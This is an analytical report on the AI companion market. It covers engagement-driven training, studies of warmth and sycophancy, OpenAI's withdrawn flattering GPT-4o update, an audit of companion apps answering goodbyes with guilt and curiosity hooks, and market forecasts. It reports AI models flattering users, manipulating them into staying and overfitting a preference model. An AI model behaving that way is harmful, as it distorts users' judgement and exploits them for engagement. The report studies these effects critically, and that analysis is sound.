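*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) is Chai's early account of the middle steps. The company counted a reply as engaging if, for example, the user answered it. Chai trained a second model to predict engagement, had the chatbot write several candidate replies at each turn, and showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was weak by today's standards, so gains that large would be hard to repeat.

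Every tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which favours apps that already have many users. But Chai released its data and models, so rivals could copy the method.

Meta ran a similar process on the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model. Trained reviewers picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta used signals from real users, such as whether they answered within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gain was a 19.4% increase in use per active user.

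Over the same period, the share of the model's replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the model refused far fewer harmless requests. Few users would object to the last two changes. Meta was also fixing faults and adding pictures, so not all of these changes came from engagement testing.

Meta overtrained version 12 to score well with the model that predicts what users like. Its predicted scores were unusually high, but its replies filled up with emojis and the same measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta found the problem in the week-long test and corrected it in later versions, but a test that short can't catch harm that takes months to appear.

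### A worked example

Suppose a company gives two variants of a companion to 1,000 users each, and nobody new joins. Variant A keeps 84% of its users each month, and variant B keeps 80%. After 12 months, A has 1,000 × 0.84¹² = 123 users and B has 1,000 × 0.80¹² = 69. The difference of four percentage points in monthly retention has raised A's share of the remaining users from 50% to 64%.

If each variant gained the same number of new users every month, the gap would be smaller, and A's share would settle at about 56%. A constant monthly departure rate is also a simplification, because real users leave fastest at the start. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, compares models by the share of users who return early on and by how quickly that share then declines.

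Retention alone doesn't tell a company which variant makes more money. If monthly profit and retention stay constant, the total for each user is:

**profit over a user's whole stay = monthly profit ÷ (1 − monthly retention)**

The average user stays 6.25 months with A and 5 months with B. Suppose each user brings in 50 cents a month, but A's users send 40% more messages, so each user costs A 56 cents a month and B 40 cents.

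| Profit over a user's whole stay | Variant A (84%) | Variant B (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| At these costs | −$0.38 | $0.50 |
| Costs halved | $1.38 | $1.50 |
| Costs cut by three-quarters | $2.25 | $2.00 |

At the original costs, A loses money on every user, and its better retention makes the loss larger, so a company that cares about profit would choose B. A becomes the better choice only when computing is much cheaper. Falling inference costs could therefore strengthen selection for engagement over the next ten years, even if users' tastes stay the same.

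A warmer manner increases use. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general assistant, to a warm or neutral persona running on the same model for 18 days. People with the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges but only 8.1% more sessions, so the company's computing work probably grew faster than the number of visits. Among people whose first message was social, the warm persona raised later sessions by 49.4%. The experiment didn't measure payments, so we can't tell whether the extra use paid for itself.

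Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 even though its users averaged up to 120 minutes a day. But outside money had kept it running for years before that, and a company with such funding can keep training its model for engagement while it loses money.

### What users of a warmer AI want and like

The most detailed evidence on warmth comes from the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, from cold and formal to very affectionate. The versions differed in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as expressing affection or a wish to continue the relationship. Each version used a different setting of a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour.

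The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version for all four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier sessions. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

On 100-point scales, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the versions that avoided relationships. The moderately warm setting did best, and the most affectionate one put people off. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the AI.

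The warm versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder versions more. At that rate, the lead would have disappeared after about two more weeks.

Attachment lasted better than enjoyment. People who used warm versions of the AI reported 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more interest in seeking AI companionship. Sadness grew over the month even as people felt less understood, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, attachment rose while enjoyment fell. Warm versions made this pattern more common by about 4 percentage points.

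The behavioural evidence was less clear. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average a warm version made this no more likely than a cold one.

Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, although people felt slightly better right after each chat. Memory of earlier sessions made little difference to most results, even though companion apps promote it heavily.

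Retention and spending show whether people come back to a companion, not whether they enjoy using it. A company that uses these measures to choose between versions could pick one that people like less each week but find harder to give up. A week-long test would favour warmth even more, because it would end before the appeal faded.

Kirk and colleagues also checked whether models on the market were becoming warmer. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was just over halfway from unmodified Llama to the setting that people in the experiment liked best.

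Commercial selection would produce this trend, but so would a decision by a few companies to make their assistants friendlier. The trend also covers models in general rather than companion apps. It can't continue to 2036, because at 0.95 points a year even a model at the bottom of the scale would reach the top in under ten years, and people already disliked the most affectionate version.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o protests

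Users also favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who used the flattering model were more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Participants gave these opinions after one conversation, so they don't show that flattery keeps people using a model for months.

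In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that reflected this preference. The update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Its early view, quoted by Willison (2025), was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but good A/B test results persuaded the company to release it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

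In spring 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, others protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for a time. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people with AI partners through 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than pressure from friends or public opinion. Some wrote instructions to bring back their companion's old personality, and others moved it to a different company's chatbot.

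The forum has over 75,000 members, a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience, and the study recruited people already committed to an AI relationship, so it can't show how many ordinary users missed GPT-4o. Still, the protests showed that a small group can change a mass product if its members care enough. They also gave companies a reason to avoid changing a popular personality, including one that flatters, and rivals a reason to imitate it.

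### Hooks at the moment of leaving

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives it a chance to delay them. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing product from a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

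The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read one of the replies in an imagined chat and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
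| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Asks why the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in roleplay | 1.59 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people talking, but curiosity hooks worked best and did no measurable damage to the app's appeal. Begging and force made people want to leave for good. A company that tested these replies on retention would probably drop the begging and keep the curiosity hooks. People who stayed did so out of curiosity, anger or politeness, and there was no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it.

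The extra messages are worth very little. In the earlier example of an app that charges 0.3 cents per message, the best hook would earn about 0.4 cents in profit each time. A regular user brings in $1.15 a month, so losing that user a month early would cancel the profit from about 300 hooks. These tactics make commercial sense only if they also bring people back the next day, which the experiments didn't test.

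The audit can't show that the companies intended any of this. Users write many of the characters, and a possessive boyfriend is a stock figure in romantic fiction. Chai, which has published its methods of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, so such training doesn't always lead to clingy farewells.

### Six traits under three ways of charging

No published experiment has compared the same trait under different payment models, so the table below is an inference from the costs of each model and evidence on what users prefer.

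| Trait | Subscription | Advertising | Payment per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Enough to make people renew, since extra chat adds cost | More, if ads earn more than messages cost | More, until it puts people off |
| Agreement | Favoured if users still feel supported when they renew | Favoured, since an argument can end the session | Favoured, though a good story needs some conflict |
| Honesty about being an AI | Little effect | Slightly penalised if it spoils the illusion | Slightly penalised if it spoils the illusion |
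| Claims to have feelings | Mild claims help, but begging risks a cancellation | Mild claims lengthen chats | Most favoured, because they can also sell gifts |
| Respect for the user's other relationships | Favoured, since a busy user pays the same and costs less | Penalised, since an evening with friends shows no ads | Penalised, since an evening with friends sells no messages |
| Willingness to end a chat | Favoured, since it saves computing | Penalised if ads are profitable | Penalised |

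Warmth and agreement are separate traits, but training for one tends to produce the other. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery distorted people's judgement just as much in a neutral tone as in a friendly one, so a company could sell a warm companion that disagrees. But when Kirk and colleagues moved their steering vector from its coldest test setting to its warmest, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Companies that want warmth without flattery will probably have to train against flattery directly.

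Telling users they are talking to an AI probably costs companies little. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice influenced people equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. An app can therefore display the AI disclosure that some laws require and still use a human voice, typing indicators and a life story.

Claims to have feelings work best in moderation. They were part of the relationship-seeking behaviour that people liked at a moderate level and disliked at full strength. The chatbot that said it existed only for the user got four times as many further messages as the neutral one, but it also made people much keener to quit. An app that sells gifts for its characters has an extra reason to make the characters seem grateful or hurt.

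Respect for other relationships has the least direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A companion could weaken a friendship by repeatedly agreeing that the user was right, even if it never criticised the friend.

The farewell audit gives only weak evidence that the payment model affects an app's willingness to end a chat, the trait it should affect most. The three apps that carried ads at the time averaged 43% manipulative replies, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, which had no ads. But Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five. Replika sells subscriptions and add-ons, so longer chats raise its costs without bringing in advertising revenue, yet nearly a third of its replies to farewells were manipulative. Getting users into the habit of returning, or having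 another chance to sell an add-on, may be worth more to Replika than a few extra messages cost.

### What holds these traits back

Legal risk discourages the crudest behaviour. In the farewell study, people who read the begging or forceful replies were more likely to say the company should be liable for harm (about 76 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 for a neutral farewell). The curiosity hook caused no significant increase, so fear of lawsuits may push companies towards tactics users don't notice. The main lawsuits and the strictest rules concern minors, which leaves companies much freer with adults.

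Brand matters most to companies that mainly sell products other than companionship. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it, because ChatGPT's reputation is worth far more than a small rise in approval ratings. A little-known companion app has less reputation to lose, and its users may have chosen it for behaviour that would embarrass a larger company.

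Business customers pay for finished work, and warmth adds little to it. In the Agnes AI experiment, the warm persona had no significant effect on the first session of people who arrived with a task, although they came back somewhat more often later. Employers who pay for an assistant have no reason to want their staff to have longer conversations with it about the same task. Makers of general assistants therefore have a reason to keep the default personality restrained, but companion apps rarely have business customers.

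Some companies have also published principles for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude discourages engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Outsiders can hold a company to these principles, but the company can change them. OpenAI released its flattering update after publishing its rule against sycophancy.

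Finally, Elon University's survey suggested that some users dislike flattery, and people in the British experiment also came to like the colder versions. A company could gain from this by letting users choose a personality, as several large providers now do. Users would then be under less pressure to accept a single manner, but those who most want flattery could get more of it.

Most of these pressures affect large general assistants and have little effect on small companion apps. The two kinds of product could therefore become more different, with assistants settling at moderate warmth and companion apps offering whatever their users will pay for. If most companionship use moves to assistants, restraint will become more common, unless advertising becomes a large part of the assistants' income.

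### Models that seem conscious

An AI companion that says it missed the user raises the question of whether it can feel anything. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. In a 2025 essay on what he called "seemingly conscious AI", he argued that companies should not build models that appear to have feelings, because people would believe the feelings were real and start to campaign for the models' rights. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that Suleyman had called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous". He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

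Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it takes some precautions in case they do. Since 2025 some of its models have been able to end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2026 it banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, so it would affect few people who use AI for roleplay. The case for such measures is that they have few downsides and would matter a great deal if the models could suffer.

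Expert opinion doesn't settle the dispute. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters when a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously.

Commercial selection can make a model's statements about its feelings poor evidence of whether it has any. If claims of feeling keep customers paying, a model may learn to make them whether or not they are true. A company that fears ridicule or regulation could also train its model to deny having feelings without knowing whether the denial is true.

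Those statements can still persuade people. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants in the British experiment rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 5 points higher for actually being conscious than people with colder versions did. A single conversation had no lasting effect on whether people thought AI was actually conscious. A large companion market could therefore increase public support for AI rights without any new evidence that AI is conscious. Suleyman worries that people will wrongly believe AI is conscious. If Anthropic's uncertainty is justified, there is also the opposite risk that companies will train models to deny real feelings because the denials are better for business.

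## Published forecasts and how they were made

The median expert in the most careful published forecast expects 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030, up from 6% in 2025. Market-research firms forecast revenue instead, and several expect more than $400 billion a year by 2034 or 2035. Spending would have to roughly double every year for eight years to reach that level. The expert forecast is plausible, although whether it is judged correct could depend on which poll is used. The largest revenue forecasts start from 2025 values far above what users are known to have spent.

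### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as from members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In autumn 2025 the panel estimated what share of American adults would say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. Each person gave a middle estimate, a low estimate that the actual share had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it had a 25% chance of exceeding.

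| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Typical expert's own low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

The third column shows disagreement among experts, and the fourth shows each expert's own uncertainty. For 2040, a quarter of experts expected less than 16%, a quarter expected more than 40%, and a tenth expected more than 60%. Superforecasters gave similar answers. The median member of the public expected only 20% by 2040.

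The median forecasts rise by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year, so the typical expert expects steady growth rather than a sudden takeoff. A straight line through these forecasts gives about 24% for the end of 2036. At today's population, 15% of adults is about 40 million people and 30% is about 81 million.

Many experts with high forecasts cited loneliness, which the US Surgeon General called an epidemic in 2023. One expert with a low forecast treated the share of adults who go to therapy, about a quarter, as a ceiling. Neither loneliness nor therapy use is a good guide to demand, because most companion users in Elon University's survey wanted entertainment and only a fifth had turned to AI when lonely.

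Other forecasters with high estimates expected companionship to spread through cars, glasses and kitchen speakers, in many short exchanges during the day. This could raise daily use without anyone looking for a companion, but people might not call it companionship in a poll. One panelist already had AI in all three and didn't use it for company, but missed it when it wasn't available.

Another forecast compared companions with Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. The comparison suggests how widespread daily use can become, but unlike Facebook, a companion doesn't become more useful to each person as their friends join.

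Many forecasters who gave high estimates also thought regulation was unlikely. That was a poor prediction, since California, Washington, Oregon and China all adopted new rules for AI companions within about a year. The error may not affect their forecasts much, because the strictest rules protect minors and the question counts only adults.

Forecasters with low estimates doubted that AI could replace human company, and some thought most people would see relying on it as a kind of failure. They also expected older people to resist it and the novelty to fade. Forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that young adults use companions most, but disagreed about whether this group will keep using them.

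### Which poll settles the question

The panel started from AP-NORC's 6% figure for daily use, which came from a single poll of 1,437 people. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 8%. The poll also found that 16% had ever used AI for companionship, so the 6% figure implies that more than a third of those people were daily users. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, about one in eight of those who had sought company or support from AI in the past year did so daily. The British question was broader and probably included more occasional users, but the gap is large enough to make the 6% look high.

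The headline question mentions only companionship, but the rule for settling it accepts polls about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". Murphy and colleagues use this broader wording when they summarize the 15% forecast, and they compare that forecast with AP-NORC's 6%, which came from the narrower wording. Part of any measured rise could therefore come from the change in wording.

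Existing surveys give very different figures for daily use:

| What the survey asked about | Where | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship, undefined (AP-NORC) | United States | 6% |
| Companionship, social interaction or emotional support (Kirk and colleagues) | Britain | 4% |
| AI companions, such as Replika or Character.AI | Britain | About 1.5% |
| Emotional support | Worldwide | 15% |

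The third row comes from a 2026 survey. *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that 20.2% of people had ever used an AI companion and that 7.6% of those used one daily. The 20.2% may include many people who counted ChatGPT as a companion, because earlier results from Kirk and colleagues imply that only about 2% of British adults had used a purpose-built one.

The last row comes from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Its respondents are probably not representative of Americans, because 67% of them used AI for emotional support at least monthly, far more than in any national survey. If they were representative, the figure in that row would mean that the panel's median forecast for 2030 had already come true.

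The biggest threat to the 10% forecast is Pew's February 2026 finding that 4% of American adults ever use chatbots for companionship. Daily use can't be higher than that on the same wording, so the forecast would almost certainly fail if Pew repeated the question in 2027 and asked about frequency. A poll that counted use for emotional support could give a much higher figure in the same month.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, will judge the forecasts against the most recent reliable national poll. If there isn't one, it will survey at least 1,000 adults through an online platform such as Prolific. People who sign up for paid online surveys probably use AI more than average, so this fallback would favour the higher forecasts. Repeating AP-NORC's exact question on the same kind of survey panel would be a fairer test.

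### Evidence since the panel's forecast

Daily use has to grow by about 23% a year to go from 6% in mid-2025 to 10% by the end of 2027. So far, the evidence for more daily users is weak. According to Sensor Tower, the hours Americans spend on companion apps grew by 22% in the year to early 2026, close to the forecast rate, but the same people may have chatted for longer. YouGov found no increase in the share who had ever tried AI companionship, and Folk and Dunn found no significant change in how often people used chatbots socially.

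The panel's later published results do not repeat the companionship question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts in the April–May 2026 wave raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040. Asked about the next 20 years, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Respondents who thought so could be expecting more companionship use, but they could equally be worried about social media or work.

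Experts may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. If better models were enough to draw people to companions, the panel's companionship forecast would probably be too low as well. But the share of people who had tried AI companionship didn't rise between YouGov's two polls, even though models improved a great deal in that time.

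After criticism recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report's description of a different question, to make clear that panelists had been predicting what the panel itself would later say about the speed of AI progress. The companionship question doesn't have this problem, because polls of the public will settle it.

Even if the forecast is right, the market may not be huge. If all 40 million daily users in 2030 used dedicated apps and each brought in $1.39 a month, the estimate for Chai, they would generate about $670 million a year. Daily users probably pay more than average, but they would have to pay hundreds of times the average to support the largest revenue forecasts.

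### Market-research estimates for 2025

Published estimates of the market's value in 2025 run from $0.6 billion to $366 billion, a factor of about 600. The lowest comes from 360iResearch's *AI Companion Platform Market*, which the reseller GII Research lists. The highest comes from *The AI Companionship Economy* (Cuofano, 2026), a business newsletter that names no source for it. The $366 billion figure is more than four times what people spent on mobile games in 2025.

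The forecasts differ partly because they define the market differently. The Business Research Company's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companion Global Market Report 2025* includes microprocessors, cameras and wearable devices. Versha V.'s *AI Companion Market* (2025) includes products that are companions mainly in name, such as a Zebra Technologies tool for shop workers and Software AG's program for analysing business processes.

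Towards Healthcare's *AI Virtual Companions Market Revenue Analysis and Future Outlook* attributes 33% of revenue to enterprises and 18% to educational institutions. The other 49%, from individual consumers, would be $11.7 billion in 2026. Even without business customers, then, the forecast is nine times the $1.3 billion that dedicated companion products will probably earn.

The $0.6 billion estimate also covers AI chips, customer support and medical diagnostics. Its list of companies includes Oracle and the chipmaker NXP but omits Character.AI and Replika's developer. The same publisher's *AI Companion Software Market* puts the software market alone at $8 billion, 13 times as much.

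The publishers' free summaries rarely show how they reached their totals. 360iResearch says it interviewed executives, reviewed public documents and checked sources against each other, but doesn't explain how it used this research to reach $597.98 million. Its full report starts at $3,939. Publishers also have a reason to define the market broadly, because reports on large, fast-growing markets are easier to sell.

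Some of the breakdowns are hard to interpret. Towards Healthcare divides revenue between natural language processing, machine learning and generative AI, although a single companion app uses all three. Fortune Business Insights' *AI Companion Market Size, Share, and Industry Analysis* cites the US Census Bureau for its figure of 4.2 million American households using companion apps, but doesn't name the survey. If each of those households paid $120 a year, the total would be about $0.5 billion, whereas the company values the market at $37.7 billion.

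Several estimates agree closely, which can make them look more reliable than they are. Fortune Business Insights' figure is close to the $34 billion in Roots Analysis' *AI Virtual Companions Market* and the $38.9 billion in MarketPublishers' *AI Companion market Outlook 2026-2034* (2025). *Global AI Companion Market Size Study & Forecast* and Spherical Insights' *Global AI Companion Market Size was valued at USD 554.50 Billion* (2025) both imply about $37 billion.

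The reports may not be independent. Fortune Business Insights, Roots Analysis and MarketPublishers divide the market into almost the same four uses: mental health support, social interaction, education and personal assistance. Copying or a shared template could explain both these categories and the similar totals.

### How compounding enlarges the differences

A forecast usually applies the same growth rate to a starting value every year, so an error in the starting value changes every later value by the same percentage. Forecasts also differ in the growth rate they use. Over nine years, 7.4% annual growth nearly doubles a market, while 32.1% multiplies it by about 12.

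| Source | Value for 2025 | Forecast | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360iResearch | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion by 2032 | 7% |
| *AI Companion Software Market* | $8.0 billion | $15.1 billion by 2032 | 9% |
| The Business Research Company | $18.4 billion | $54.2 billion by 2029 | 31% |
| Towards Healthcare | $18.6 billion | $227 billion by 2035 | 28% |
| Roots Analysis | $34 billion | $361 billion by 2035 | 26% |
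| Spherical Insights | About $37 billion (implied) | $555 billion by 2035 | 31% |
| Fortune Business Insights | $37.7 billion | $436 billion by 2034 | 31% |
| MarketPublishers | $38.9 billion | $476 billion by 2034 | 32% |
| Versha V. | About $42 billion (implied) | $183 billion by 2031 | 28% |
| Cuofano | $366 billion | $972 billion by 2035 | 10% |

Some published growth rates don't match the forecasts they accompany. Global Market Insights' *AI Companion App Market Size & Share 2026* (2025) starts from $17.2 billion in 2025 and gives an annual growth rate of 27.4% through 2034. That would produce about $152 billion, but its forecast for 2034 is $115.3 billion. Versha V.'s highlights give a growth rate of 183% a year, which would make the market worth about $48 trillion by 2031. The rate is apparently a misprint of the $183 billion forecast.

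SNS Insider's *AI Companion App Market* is more conservative, forecasting growth from $6.9 billion in 2024 to $31.1 billion by 2032. But its 2024 figure is still several times the most that users and advertisers are likely to spend on dedicated products in 2026.

### What $436 billion would require

The growth needed to reach a forecast is:

**required yearly growth = (target ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1**

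Fortune Business Insights forecasts a market of $436 billion by 2034. To reach that from $1.3 billion in 2026, the market would have to grow by 107% a year for eight years. The required growth falls to 96% a year if the 2026 market is $2 billion, the high estimate, and to about 86% if $1.8 billion from general assistants is added to the $1.3 billion. The $1.8 billion is the upper figure from Qian and colleagues for 2025.

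The market could grow at that rate for a while. Companion revenue has grown at least that fast on average since early 2023, according to Sensor Tower, so an optimist can fairly argue that the market is already on course.

But that growth would have to continue at a much larger scale. On this path, companion products would take in $24 billion in 2030 and $102 billion in 2032, more than people spent on all mobile games in 2025. The total for 2033 would be $211 billion, more than people now spend in all apps in a year. The 2034 total is equivalent to a billion people each paying $36 a month, whereas only about 2% to 3% of Character.AI's users paid $10 a month.

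The starting value matters far more here than the growth rate. If the market grew from $1.3 billion at Fortune Business Insights' rate of 31.24%, it would reach about $11 billion in 2034, roughly a fortieth of the size the company forecasts.

### Investors and executives

ARK Invest, an American fund manager, estimated in 2024 that AI companionship could grow from about $30 million a year to $70–150 billion a year by 2030. ARK sells funds that invest in new technology and has invested in AI companies, so it benefits when investors expect rapid growth.

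Steady growth from $30 million to ARK's range would put the market at $400 million to $500 million in 2026. Actual spending is well above that, but partly because ARK's starting value was too low. Sensor Tower's data imply that users were already spending about $50 million a year through the app stores in early 2023. To reach ARK's range in 2030, the market would still have to grow by 171% to 228% a year from $1.3 billion in 2026.

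The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation. A few months later, its partners published *It's Not a Computer, It's a Companion!*, an optimistic essay about AI companions. Google's 2024 deal reportedly bought out Character.AI's investors at about two and a half times that valuation, but the app has since sold for a small fraction of it. Investors can therefore profit even when a forecast turns out badly for the company, so a firm's investment doesn't prove what it expects over ten years.

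Mustafa Suleyman predicted in September 2023 that everyone would have a personal AI assistant within five years. He was then running Inflection AI, which made Pi, a friendly conversational assistant. Taken literally, the prediction will almost certainly fail, since only 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026.

The prediction was also about a helper more than a friend. Microsoft has since blurred that distinction by calling its Copilot assistant an "AI companion". Versha V. describes Copilot as managing schedules and simplifying tasks. If companies call every assistant a companion, a prediction that most people will have an AI companion could come true even if the number of people who seek company from AI stays the same.

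In a podcast interview in spring 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the average American has fewer than three friends but wants something like 15. He also said the stigma around AI companions would fade as people learned to explain why the companions were valuable. His company, Meta, sells advertising around social activity and was building AI characters at the time.

The gap Zuckerberg cited between the 3 friends people have and the 15 they want measures demand for friends, not for AI. He may still be right about the long run, but over the year after he made the claim, the share of Americans who told YouGov they would not consider AI companionship rose.

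Financial interest doesn't seem to drive the expert panel's results. Across their questions, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the answers of panelists from industry, universities and policy organisations, and these differences were rarely statistically significant.

### What sceptics expect

Sceptics make three predictions, each with different consequences for a forecast. One is that the novelty will fade. Kirk and colleagues found some support for this, since the appeal of a warm AI over a cold one shrank within a month. But three-quarters of the established Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a year later were still using chatbots. Novelty probably leads many people to try a companion once but has less effect on those who stay beyond the first few weeks.

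Another is that stigma will persist. YouGov's figures support this for now, and so does Match Group's finding that many young women would not date someone who uses a companion app. Stigma also makes the panel's forecast harder to test, since people who hide their use won't report it to a pollster.

Others expect general assistants to absorb the demand, as Sacra does for ordinary character chat. They are sceptical about dedicated apps but optimistic about how many people will use AI for companionship. By 2030, 15% of adults could be using ChatGPT for companionship every day while companion apps' revenue falls, in which case the panel and the sceptics would both be right.

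### Forecasts that have come due

Only a few specific predictions from 2023 to 2025 can be checked so far:

| Prediction | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI had enough money for 18 months (its chief executive at the time, Perella) | October 2024 | It lasted 24 months |
| Companion apps would take in over $120 million in 2025 (Appfigures) | August 2025 | Probably too low |
| ChatGPT would get an adult mode in December 2025 (Sam Altman) | October 2025 | OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it |
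| Character.AI would end 2025 with a run rate of $50 million (its next chief executive, Karandeep Anand) | October 2025 | It reached about $64 million by August 2026 |

Appfigures' forecast looks too low because Sensor Tower's figures imply that companion apps took in about $115 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The differences between the two firms' methods don't seem large enough to explain the gap.

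Anand's revenue target was realistic, though the December figure isn't public. Character.AI still went bankrupt, so a forecaster can be right about sales and wrong about which companies will survive. Altman's announcement shows why a product plan shouldn't be treated as a forecast, even when the company has the technology and the customers.

Market-research firms have done little to test their own forecasts. The Business Research Company predicted in the 2025 edition of its report that the market would reach $18.35 billion that year. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companion Global Market Report 2026* gives the same figure for 2025 and uses it as the starting point for a forecast of $70.91 billion by 2030. The new forecast is almost the same as the old forecast for 2029 plus one more year of growth at the same rate. Fortune Business Insights also published its 2025 estimate before the year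 had ended and kept it in the June 2026 version of its page.

None of the main long-range forecasts has reached its end date yet. Polls taken during 2027 will settle the panel's first companionship forecast at the start of 2028, and Suleyman's five-year forecast ends in September 2028.

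## Scenarios to 2036

In the most likely scenario, which has about a one in three chance, dedicated companion products bring in between $3 billion and $10 billion a year by 2036, up from about $1.3 billion in 2026. The number of people who use AI for companionship could grow faster than revenue, because most of them use general assistants and pay nothing extra for companionship.

### How new products spread

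A successful product usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new people to reach. Plotted over time, its share of the population makes an S shape. The simplest formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

**share using it = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))**

The ceiling is the highest share the product will ever reach. The speed of adoption is *r*, the year is *t*, the year in which use reaches half the ceiling is *m*, and *e* is about 2.718. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds (users divided by non-users) grow by the same percentage every year, so products are easy to compare.

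The marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that also gives a reason for the shape. Some people adopt a product on their own initiative, and others copy people who already have it:

**new adopters in a year = ceiling × (p + q × F) × (1 − F)**

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, *p* measures independent adoption and *q* measures imitation. Starting from zero, the share after *t* years is:

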